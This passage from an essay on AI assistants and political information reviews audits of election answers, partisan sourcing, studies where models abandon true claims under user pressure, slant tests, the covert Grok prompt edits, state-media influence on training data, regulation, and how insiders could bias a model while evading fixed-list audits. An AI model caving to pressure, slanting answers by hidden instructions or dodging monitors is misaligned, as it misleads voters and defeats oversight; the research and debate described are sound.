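Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports much worse results. Experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots, and Forum AI says 90% of those about the midterms had at least one serious flaw, which could be a factual error, an obvious political slant or a source controlled by a foreign government. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the share of election answers with factual errors at nearly 36%.

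The two audits used different questions, judges and months, so 5.1% and 36% may both be accurate. Answer length can also greatly affect the error rate when researchers count answers with at least one error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has about a 33% chance.

In January 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten claims that were spreading online, all of them false. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This is closer to the figure a user needs, but NewsGuard chose claims that were likely to cause trouble, and a chatbot can repeat a claim without calling it settled.

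Refusals make chatbots' error rates harder to compare over time, because a chatbot that refuses difficult questions makes fewer errors but leaves more users without an answer. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* describes an earlier NewsGuard test, from August 2025, in which ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time. Over the previous year, the share of questions they declined to answer had fallen from 31% to zero as developers added live web search.

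Error rates alone don't show whether an assistant is *well calibrated*, meaning that the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true about 90% of the time. An assistant that gives a wrong registration deadline but suggests checking it with the county does less harm than one that states the same date flatly. Calibration is especially hard to measure on disputed questions because researchers often have no agreed answers to compare with. They could take questions that experts once disputed but have since resolved, and test a model trained only on text from before the resolution. The share of losing views that the model marked as settled would be only a rough estimate of the 5% or 40% in the opening calculation, because the questions experts have resolved may be easier than the ones they are still arguing about.

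### What assistants cite

An assistant with web search depends on the sources it finds. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results of an audit that two NewsGuard analysts described in *Politico* in September 2026. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues recently covered by 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of 168 responses, and only one response mentioned that the source was partisan.

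The rate would surely be lower for ordinary questions, because NewsGuard asked about subjects it knew these sites had covered. The comparison between chatbots is also weak. ChatGPT cited the sites in 70.8% of its responses, Copilot in 54.2% and Claude in 50%, but if each chatbot answered 24 questions, Copilot and Claude differ by only one response. Left-leaning sites appeared about three times as often as right-leaning ones, but the analysts thought this might just be because the left-leaning sites published much more.

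Citing a partisan site can make one campaign's message look like an independent report, even if the answer is true. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) gives an example. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, the chatbot ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the most detailed published plan, and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the site had published were about McCann. Levy thinks readers reasonably take the top position as a recommendation, and a reader who did so here would have been relying on an advertisement for McCann.

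Better sources can greatly improve how well AI models check facts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models checked claims with and without a selection of relevant evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best system scored 0.90 with the evidence, up from 0.27 without it. The researchers concluded that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, and less by how they reason about it.

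If that is right, assistants should be most reliable on questions that many careful people have written about, such as the safety of GM foods now on the market. They should be least reliable on new questions, where good sources are scarce and users may be most eager for a definite answer.

### Whether assistants hold their position

An assistant that calls a claim settled should not drop it just because the user keeps objecting. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this with five propositions that hardly anyone disputes, including that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They told a model that a proposition was false and, when it disagreed, pressed it with a series of challenges that offered no evidence about the proposition itself.

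Some challenges appealed to friendship and asked the model to trust the user. Others argued that a model learns everything from data it can't check, so it has no right to be sure of anything. The researchers also used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised how it argued. They recorded a failure if the model endorsed the false claim or said it was suspending judgment.

Every model tested eventually gave way. The eight models tested in autumn 2025 usually did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship alone. Some of the eight newer models tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but eventually gave way to philosophical arguments. A typical model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, and then that it could not defend the particular claim either.

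These results are less alarming than they may sound. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as failing if it gave way even once, so the results don't show how often models fail. Few users would challenge a model so many times, and suspending judgment about arithmetic is a milder failure than asserting that 2 + 2 = 5. The study deliberately left out political and moral claims, on which models might give way after fewer or more challenges.

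But a user who badgers an assistant into agreement learns nothing about the question if the assistant would eventually agree whether the claim was true or false. Asking it to look at the evidence again can be more useful. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to review its sources and summarise them, which he says usually produces a better second answer.

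### Slant and error

Tests of political slant don't measure reliability, because a one-sided answer can be correct and a balanced one badly wrong. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

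Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. Their answers steer users on a question of values, though they aren't factual errors, since no study could establish whether the state should be allowed to execute people. On other topics, a one-sided answer may be accurate. The Decoder points out that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with the scientific consensus, so a model that gave both sides equal support could score well by being less accurate.

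In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, looked for slant by drawing up 50 pairs of political topics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and giving models the same instruction for both topics in a pair. In one example, a leading model wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering a narrower criticism with many qualifications instead. A user who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

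An AI judge rated how evenly a model framed the two topics in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques that includes selective quotation and one-sided caveats. Phan and colleagues call the average *Sentiment Consistency*. A separate judge rated how directly each answer helped the user, and the average over single answers is called *Helpfulness Consistency*. They use both scores because a model could frame topics evenly by hedging everything, or be very helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user asked about. The name *Helpfulness Consistency* is a little misleading, because a model that was equally unhelpful to both sides would score badly.

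Four models appear in both tests.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (*Washington Post*) | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

The two tests rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 looks far more slanted than Gemini in the *Post*'s test but frames paired topics almost as evenly. Grok gave fewer purely left-leaning answers than GPT-5.5 but framed paired topics the least evenly of the four. A developer could choose a test that makes its model look good, so a user who reads that an assistant is "balanced" needs to know what the testers measured.

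Phan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. For each topic they generated a left-slanted and a right-slanted answer, and rewarded the model most for answers that a judge placed halfway between the two. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so that an empty answer received no reward. With about 1,000 training prompts, the model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, higher than any other model they tested. They used different AI judges for the training and the final scores, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to write answers that one judge scores highly.

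The method seems promising for questions about values, but the midpoint between two slanted answers is not always the right answer. The midpoint between "GM food is safe" and "GM food is dangerous" is something like answer A. Phan and colleagues say their training affects only positions that left and right dispute and leaves consensus positions alone. Their consistency scores can't confirm this, because they measure symmetry, not accuracy.

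Slant can also depend on who is asking. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 American ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, just before the 2026 midterms. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Asking twice let the researchers separate memory's effect from the ordinary variation between answers. Two AI judges, which weren't told whether memory had been on, rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale.

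CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory of users moved its answers toward their own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The shift toward the user's party seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, as the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The effect is tiny, the results are preliminary, and the AI judges may be slanted. But even a tiny effect could mislead people who treat emphasis as evidence. A Democrat may take the assistant's emphasis on Democratic points as outside support for their view, when it partly reflects what the assistant has stored about them.

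### The optimistic case

An assistant can make many mistakes and still be better than what people would otherwise rely on. The philosopher Dan Williams, who raised the objection to Levy about societies with mistaken authorities, is hopeful about assistants for this reason. On the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast*, he and the researcher Sacha Altay discuss whether ChatGPT is more accurate and less biased than the average politician, pundit or voter. In an essay that the news site Hvylya summarises and quotes, Williams argues that language models could undo some of social media's damage by moving public debate back toward evidence and expertise. He calls them "a kind of anti-social media" because they favour expert consensus, whereas social media gave a platform to conspiracy theories and quack science.

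Some of the evidence supports him. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had promoted. They asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR reports that the chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either.

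The comparison favored search engines in one way, because a single accurate link was enough to pass even if the user never clicked it. But the test covered only 30 questions, all in English, and NPR checked each answer's main claims instead of every sentence. Google also objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

Altay adds that people usually give others' advice too little weight compared with their own opinions. If users treat assistants the same way, many would hold more accurate beliefs by trusting a good assistant more. Someone who chooses a television channel because it agrees with them may also get a much more slanted account of politics than the Princeton researchers found in ChatGPT, even with its memory on.

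Whether people would be better off replacing pundits with assistants also depends on how many separate sources they lose. An assistant can be more accurate than every source it replaces and still leave the public with less evidence. Suppose a pundit is 1.5 times as likely to endorse a truth as a falsehood, while an assistant is three times as likely. The assistant's endorsement justifies 75% confidence and a single pundit's only 60%, but agreement among five independent pundits would justify 88%. If the pundits disagreed, their audience would at least learn that there was a dispute. This isn't a strong defence of pundits, because they often copy one another and few people listen to five of them.

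### Shared errors and weaker dissent

In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* (2025), the philosopher Joe Slater argues that an assistant can do harm even when it accurately reports what it learned in training. Google's AI summary once advised people to eat a small rock every day, a claim that came from a satirical website. Hardly anyone would believe that, but some false claims are accepted by most people, or even most experts. Slater worries that assistants will entrench such errors and weaken challenges to orthodox views.

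Suppose 95% of what people have written about a question supports a mistaken view. An assistant that emphasises views in proportion to their support will give the critics a sentence at the end, as answer C does, or leave them out, as D does. Fewer readers might then look into the criticism, so fewer people would write about it. The next model would learn from text that favours the mistaken view even more heavily, some of it written with the previous model's help.

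Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe such feedback loops between people and AI systems and among AI systems. They say these loops narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on, and are already making ideas more uniform. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* similarly warns of "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. In farming, a monoculture can produce more food than mixed crops until a disease arrives that affects every plant.

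Altay worries less about fringe websites, which few people trust, than about outlets such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, which are right most of the time and therefore do more damage when they are wrong. The same reasoning applies to assistants. If they become more accurate, people will have better reason to trust them and less reason to check, so the remaining errors will spread further. Those errors are also more likely to be ones that experts share, since developers would already have fixed errors that experts could easily spot.

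Assistants could also strengthen dissent. Caulfield told NPR that the only published rebuttal of one false story was in Turkish, and that a chatbot found it and explained it to him. A lone critic whose good argument is ignored by newspapers might reach more people through an assistant that reads widely. Yang and colleagues also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, though they don't expect this to happen by default.

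Answers like B leave more room for dissent than answers like D, because readers of B know that there are critics. This matters little when the majority is right, but an assistant may have no way of knowing when the majority is wrong.

### The origin of COVID-19

The search for the origin of COVID-19 shows how a question can seem settled before anyone has properly investigated it. At least three claims were in circulation in early 2020:

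- The virus passed naturally from animals to people, perhaps at a market in Wuhan.
- Scientists had engineered the virus, possibly as a weapon.
- A virus, natural or modified, had escaped by accident during research in Wuhan.

In February 2020, less than three months after the first known cases, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus that causes COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. In March, five scientists argued in *Nature Medicine* that the genome showed no sign of deliberate manipulation, and said they did not think any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. They also wrote that further data could change the balance of evidence, but this qualification received much less attention. Many journalists later described the idea of a laboratory leak as debunked.

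The evidence against deliberate engineering was much stronger than the evidence against an accident. A genome may contain signs of certain kinds of manipulation, but it can't easily show whether a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting or handling samples. Commentators who treated both ideas as one conspiracy theory extended scientists' confidence about engineering to the possibility of an accident, which scientists had hardly been able to study.

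The consensus also looked broader than it was. In 2020 the same conclusion appeared in newspapers, fact-checks and social media posts, but many of these relied on the same few scientists. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published further disclosures about the competing interests of Peter Daszak, who had helped organise the statement and whose organisation had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Readers who had known about this connection would have had reason to give the statement less weight, although the connection doesn't make it false.

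Opinion on the origin of COVID-19 shifted in the spring of 2021. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that accidental release and natural spillover both remained viable explanations. Later that month, Facebook dropped its February policy of removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made. Official assessments have disagreed since then.

| Date | Who made the assessment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
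| March 2021 | Joint team of Chinese and international experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) | A laboratory incident was extremely unlikely, though the WHO's director-general said the idea needed more investigation |
| August 2021 | US intelligence agencies | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and the others were undecided |
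| Early 2023 | US Department of Energy | A laboratory incident was more likely, with low confidence |
| January 2025 | US Central Intelligence Agency | A research-related origin was more likely, with low confidence |
| June 2025 | WHO's scientific advisory group | The available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not provided |

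None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory. Many virologists still think a natural origin is more likely, and the WHO's advisers agreed in 2025. Calling the question closed in 2020 was a mistake, and would have been even if later evidence had proved a natural origin. It may also have caused what Joshi calls spillovers, because people who dismissed the idea of an accident had one less reason to ask whether such laboratories were safe.

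If today's assistants had existed in April 2020, someone might have asked one where the virus came from. An answer like D would have been, "The virus came from animals. The laboratory theory has been debunked." An assistant trained on the news of the time could easily have said this, and a second assistant would probably have relied on the same few scientists. An answer like B would have been, "Most virologists who have commented think the virus came from animals, and its genome shows no sign of deliberate engineering. Nobody has yet found the animal source, and independent investigators have not examined the laboratories in Wuhan."

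Like the first, the second answer would have steered users toward the natural explanation, but it would have needed little correction later. It also includes two warning signs that an assistant could look for on other questions: missing evidence that researchers would expect to find, and a lack of independent investigation. The claim that GM foods on sale are as safe as other foods does much better by these standards, since the National Academies reviewed the evidence more than twenty years after those foods went on sale.

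## Who decides what an assistant emphasises, and how that power can be misused

An assistant that called the COVID-19 lab-leak theory debunked in April 2020 would have been repeating the newspapers, and might have given that answer without anyone at its company choosing it. In other cases, someone does choose what the assistant emphasises. Whether users should accept steering depends partly on who makes these choices and what would stop them, or their successors, from promoting something false.

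### Where emphasis comes from

An assistant could come to play down the critics of GM food, as answer C does, in at least six ways.

| Source of emphasis | Who controls it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer selects the text, but anyone who publishes a great deal can affect it | Almost nothing |
| Ratings of draft answers | The developer, through the people or models that do the rating | Almost nothing |
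| Written rules | The developer | The rules, if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | The developer, or another business that builds a product on the model | The text, from a few companies |
| Search sources | The developer, its commercial partners, and websites that admit or block AI tools | The links in the answer, but not the pages the assistant passed over |
| Personalisation | The developer, using the user's earlier conversations | Sometimes the stored information, but not the answer a stranger would get |

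A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a company adds to every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It is probably the easiest of the six to misuse, because an employee can rewrite it in minutes, whereas new training data or ratings have no effect until the company trains the model again.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that companies deliberately shape the political content of answers according to their leaders' goals and the political climate. They add that a company can also influence readers by how it displays the journalism an answer cites.

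Outsiders can sometimes work out whether an assistant's preference comes from the model or from its web searches. For the 2026 US midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. Tapan Parikh, who leads the studio, then switched off web search for a sample of 30 races. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats*, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, but Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from the model, while Grok's came largely from what it searched for and found.

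GPT also searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Their emphasis therefore differed before they began writing their answers. Grok cited X, Elon Musk's own network, in 41% of its answers, and GPT often cited news outlets that have commercial agreements with OpenAI. Neither fact proves favouritism, but a user who sees only a list of links can't rule it out.

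Parikh's test has limits. He used a developer interface and forbade the models to hedge, whereas the consumer versions of both assistants declined to answer the same question. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could not read or remove, so hidden instructions may have contributed to its answers.

### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) describes users who had asked about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Grok's reply called the claim of white genocide "highly controversial" and described what "some argue" about attacks on white farmers. Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok,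 had often promoted the claim, which the South African government strongly denies.

Nearly two days later, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that the company did not say who. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

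Outsiders have only the company's word for most of this, but the explanation fits Golbeck's observation that the replies kept making nearly identical points, although chatbots' answers usually vary. She thought someone had written the response into Grok's instructions and had mistakenly made it appear far too often. Without that mistake, only people who asked about South Africa would have seen it. They would have read an answer in the style of A, with a disputed claim and some arguments in its favour, and might have thought it quite balanced.

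An earlier change of this kind, in February 2025, briefly made Grok suppress answers saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had altered the prompt without asking anyone.

Then in July the company itself told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) describes a Grok reply from that week that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The *New York Times* measured the effect of such changes by testing Grok on 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved right, especially on government and the economy. But about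 a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A few sentences in a prompt can therefore shift a model's answers on many subjects, though not always in the direction the prompt's writer wants.

The review process that xAI promised in May might have caught the first two changes, but it could not have stopped the third, because the people in charge of the review had approved it. Users are in much the same position whether or not a change was approved.

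### Influence from outside the company

A government can affect an assistant's answers without access to the company that makes it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how this happens.

In CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The higher figure matters more because a model presumably learns how to describe a leader mainly from text about that leader.

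Developers of commercial models seldom reveal their training data, so the researchers gave these models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3–10% of them, at least as high a rate as for phrases from ordinary web text. This suggests that the models were trained on the material, but not that it changed what they wrote about politics.

To test that, Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on state-coordinated news. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. Extra training on one kind of text is much more concentrated exposure than the same documents scattered through a vast collection, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in commercial models.

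Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. As they expected, the Chinese-language answers tended to be more favourable, and nine annotators, working blind, rated them so in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the media were less free. The researchers describe this second finding as correlational, and countries with a controlled press may differ in other ways that affect what people write online. The original audits date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since repeated them on newer models with similar results.

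This can happen even if nobody at the developer favours the Chinese government. Someone reading a state newspaper can discount what it prints, but the same person may not realise that the tone of an American assistant's answer about a Chinese leader came from state media.

Search can have a similar effect much faster. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment by Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. They gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI profiles of imaginary voters and asked which party each voter should support. All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although there were eleven parties on the ballot and others held broadly similar positions on the issues tested.

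The researchers traced this to which news sites the models could read. Japan's main news organisations block AI tools to protect their copyright, while the Communist Party's newspaper is free to everyone, and the models treated it as ordinary journalism. When voters' profiles contained no policy views, the models showed no consistent preference for the left. Nobody at the three companies or the news organisations that blocked AI tools seems to have intended the result.

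### What governments require

Laws can limit what developers emphasise, but they also give governments a say in it.

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be non-partisan, and forbids its developer to deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put both conditions into their contracts and to obtain basic documents about each model, along with a way for users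 to report answers that break the rules.

Answer B should meet both conditions, and D should fail the first because it hides the dispute over testing. Other answers could be harder to judge. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, so an official who measured neutrality by political balance might object to an answer that another official would call truthful. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so the government had already taken a side on one disputed subject when it made itself the judge of neutrality. The order applies only to what the government buys, but a company that sells the same model to everyone may adjust it for everyone.

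The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation whoever the customer is. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, an AI system breaks the ban on manipulative techniques if it meets all of these tests:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
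3. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Ordinary emphasis would rarely meet all four tests. D is arguably deceptive, but a reader who then eats food that is in fact safe has suffered no harm, and a change of belief that leads to no decision isn't covered. An assistant that left out a medicine's dangerous side effects to please an advertiser could meet all four if somebody took the medicine and fell ill. Elections are less clear, because a hidden push toward one candidate might satisfy the first three tests, but a lawyer would still have to argue that a changed vote is a significant harm. The case would also be hard to prove, because a slight shift across millions of answers may change an election even if nobody can show that it changed a particular person's vote.

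The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models may be more useful here. One measure, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), has signatories report to regulators the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. Officials may therefore be able to see instructions that users can't.

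The Chinese government openly sets some of what assistants emphasise. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content such as incitement to subvert state power. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures also require providers to improve the accuracy of their models' output, and a provider that finds accuracy and political conformity in conflict has a reason to have its model refuse to answer. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused an average of around 33% of the time on topics that are politically sensitive in China.

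### The misuse argument

Someone can accept that answers like B and C do users good and still object to letting companies steer. The objection runs as follows.

1. A company that steers users toward true views develops ways to adjust emphasis and measure the effect, and encourages users to accept this as normal.
2. The same methods can promote false views.
3. Control of the methods can pass to someone with worse aims, such as a new owner, a government that threatens the company, or a single employee.
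4. Users who have accepted steering will be slower to notice or object when its aim changes.

If all this is right, the downsides of steering include the harm a later controller could do with it, even if the present controller has good intentions. It doesn't follow that every company will misuse steering. The experiments in which models promoted conspiracy theories support the argument's second step, and the Grok case supports the third, but the fourth is mostly conjecture.

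The most worrying misuse is in elections, where a few insiders, acting for themselves or under pressure from a politician, could bias a widely used model in the weeks before a vote. Most testing happens before a company releases a model, so it might not catch a later change. Conversations are private, and a user who noticed something odd would probably assume it was a technical fault. The winner might be in office before anyone established what had happened.

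A biased assistant could matter in a close race even if it persuaded few voters. Suppose one candidate leads by 1 percentage point, a fifth of voters discuss the election with the assistant, and it persuades 2.5% of those voters to switch from the leader to the rival. Half a percent of all voters would then change sides, which is enough to erase the lead. The one-fifth figure is reasonable, since Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of American voters thought they were at least somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. The 2.5% is a guess, because researchers have mostly measured what people think straight after a conversation, and by election day voters will also have heard from campaigns, friends and rival assistants.

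One reply from defenders of steering is that people who want to misuse an assistant don't need a precedent. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 didn't rely on any policy of leading with the scientific consensus. Companies will always need system prompts for ordinary purposes, so the means of misuse would remain even if every developer gave up steering.

A developer who refuses to steer leaves the influence to others. The cases from China and Japan show that this is a practical problem. A model that reflects its sources will favour whoever publishes the most, or whoever leaves their website open to it. If a developer noticed its model directing left-wing Japanese voters to one party, any adjustment to stop this would itself be a decision about what to emphasise.

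Both replies depend on how much steering *adds* to the danger. Suppose misuse would do 20 times as much harm as honest steering does good, and there is a 10% chance of misuse even without steering. If steering raises the chance to 12%, the added expected harm is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 times the benefit, so steering is still worthwhile. If it raises the chance to 20%, the added expected harm is twice the benefit. The original 10% is a reason to worry about powerful assistants, but it doesn't count against steering because that risk exists either way.

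Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but researchers could gather some of the relevant evidence. In an experiment, they could tell half the participants that an assistant's emphasis follows expert opinion, tell the rest nothing, and then slant its answers to see which group notices first. The misuse argument would be stronger if the participants who were told about expert opinion took much longer to notice. It would be weaker if unadjusted models turned out to be badly slanted on many subjects, or if outsiders usually caught dishonest changes within days.

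The risk of misuse also depends on the kind of steering. When a company's public rule is to report what most experts think and where they disagree, anyone can check the answers against that rule, and a later controller would have to break it to slant them. But if the company quietly leaves disputes out, as in D, a later controller could leave out different disputes without the answers looking any different. The misuse argument is therefore considerably stronger against D than against B.

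### What the proposed checks could detect

Published rules and prompts let users compare an answer with what the company promised. Users can then spot open departures, such as an assistant lecturing them despite a rule against it, but they can't tell from the rules why the critics in C got only one sentence.

Published prompts are more specific, and anyone who read them would have noticed a line instructing Grok on what to say about South Africa. But the Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that, of the eight companies it examined, only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their main assistants. Even those may be incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 partly on a sentence that had never appeared in its published prompts. The company was copying prompts to the public page by hand,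 and Willison suggested that it automate this. In September 2026, the public page of xAI, now called SpaceXAI, listed 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to Grok's prompts. The prompts may not have changed in those ten months, but readers can't confirm this from a page that the company itself controls.

Outside auditors question an assistant and examine its answers, so they can detect a slant whatever its source. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six developers' consumer models with 15 typical voter questions and, for each state, five more about past controversies or disputed claims. It also compared answers in English and Spanish, the kind of comparison that exposed the influence of Chinese state media.

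An audit shows only how an assistant behaved when it was tested. The Princeton researchers who found that ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate before the midterms repeated their test about a week after the vote, this time asking whom the user *should have* voted for. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, mostly a Democrat. The share of answers to such questions that cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information for OpenAI's election service, fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

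The results are preliminary, and the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense. ChatGPT's memory feature was not the cause, because the recommendations were equally common with it on and off. Either way, the first audit no longer described how ChatGPT behaved a few weeks later.

Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask assistants the same questions every day or week and keep the answers, since nobody can later find out what a model would have written last year. Their own system, AI Watchman, covers hundreds of topics. Its early results suggest that GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and that its refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They don't claim to know why, but possible causes include a company decision and an unannounced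 technical change.

Asking an assistant even a small number of questions could reveal a large change. If an assistant recommends candidates in 5.5% of its answers, as ChatGPT did after the midterms, the chance that 100 independent questions would produce no recommendation is about 0.3%. A change that affects only certain users is much harder to detect. Monitoring from a blank account won't reveal what an assistant writes to a Republican in Ohio with two years of stored conversations, and an insider who wanted to avoid detection would have most reason to change answers like these. Sending the questions through real users' accounts, as the Princeton researchers did, avoids this problem but is slow and expensive to do every week.

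Using a fixed list of questions is another limit. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) explains that a fixed list makes answers from different dates comparable but prevents researchers from following up on a strange reply. Someone inside a company who knew the list could also leave the answers to those questions alone while changing others.

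**Public input.** A developer could ask a representative group of citizens to help write its rules, much as Lepoutre proposes that citizens review what experts tell the public. The group might notice that a rule favours one side or ignores a minority, which staff with a shared outlook could easily miss. But it would not discover that an employee had broken the rule overnight. It could also get the facts wrong, since a group that resembled the public in Pew's 2015 survey would include many people who thought GM food was unsafe.

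**User-set defaults.** A setting for how an assistant treats disputed questions would move some control from the company to the user. It would detect very little by itself, although a user who had asked for the strongest arguments on each side could justifiably complain if given C. Most people would probably never change the setting, so whoever chose the default would still decide what they read. The company would also have to honour the user's choice.

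Competition between assistants makes some kinds of slant easier to see. Grok and GPT chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races in Convovo's test, so a voter who got both to choose would usually have learned that at least one was a poor guide, though not which. Competition also limits what one dishonest company can do, because it can't influence its rivals' users. It doesn't help when all the assistants share a fault, as the five models in the Japanese experiment did.
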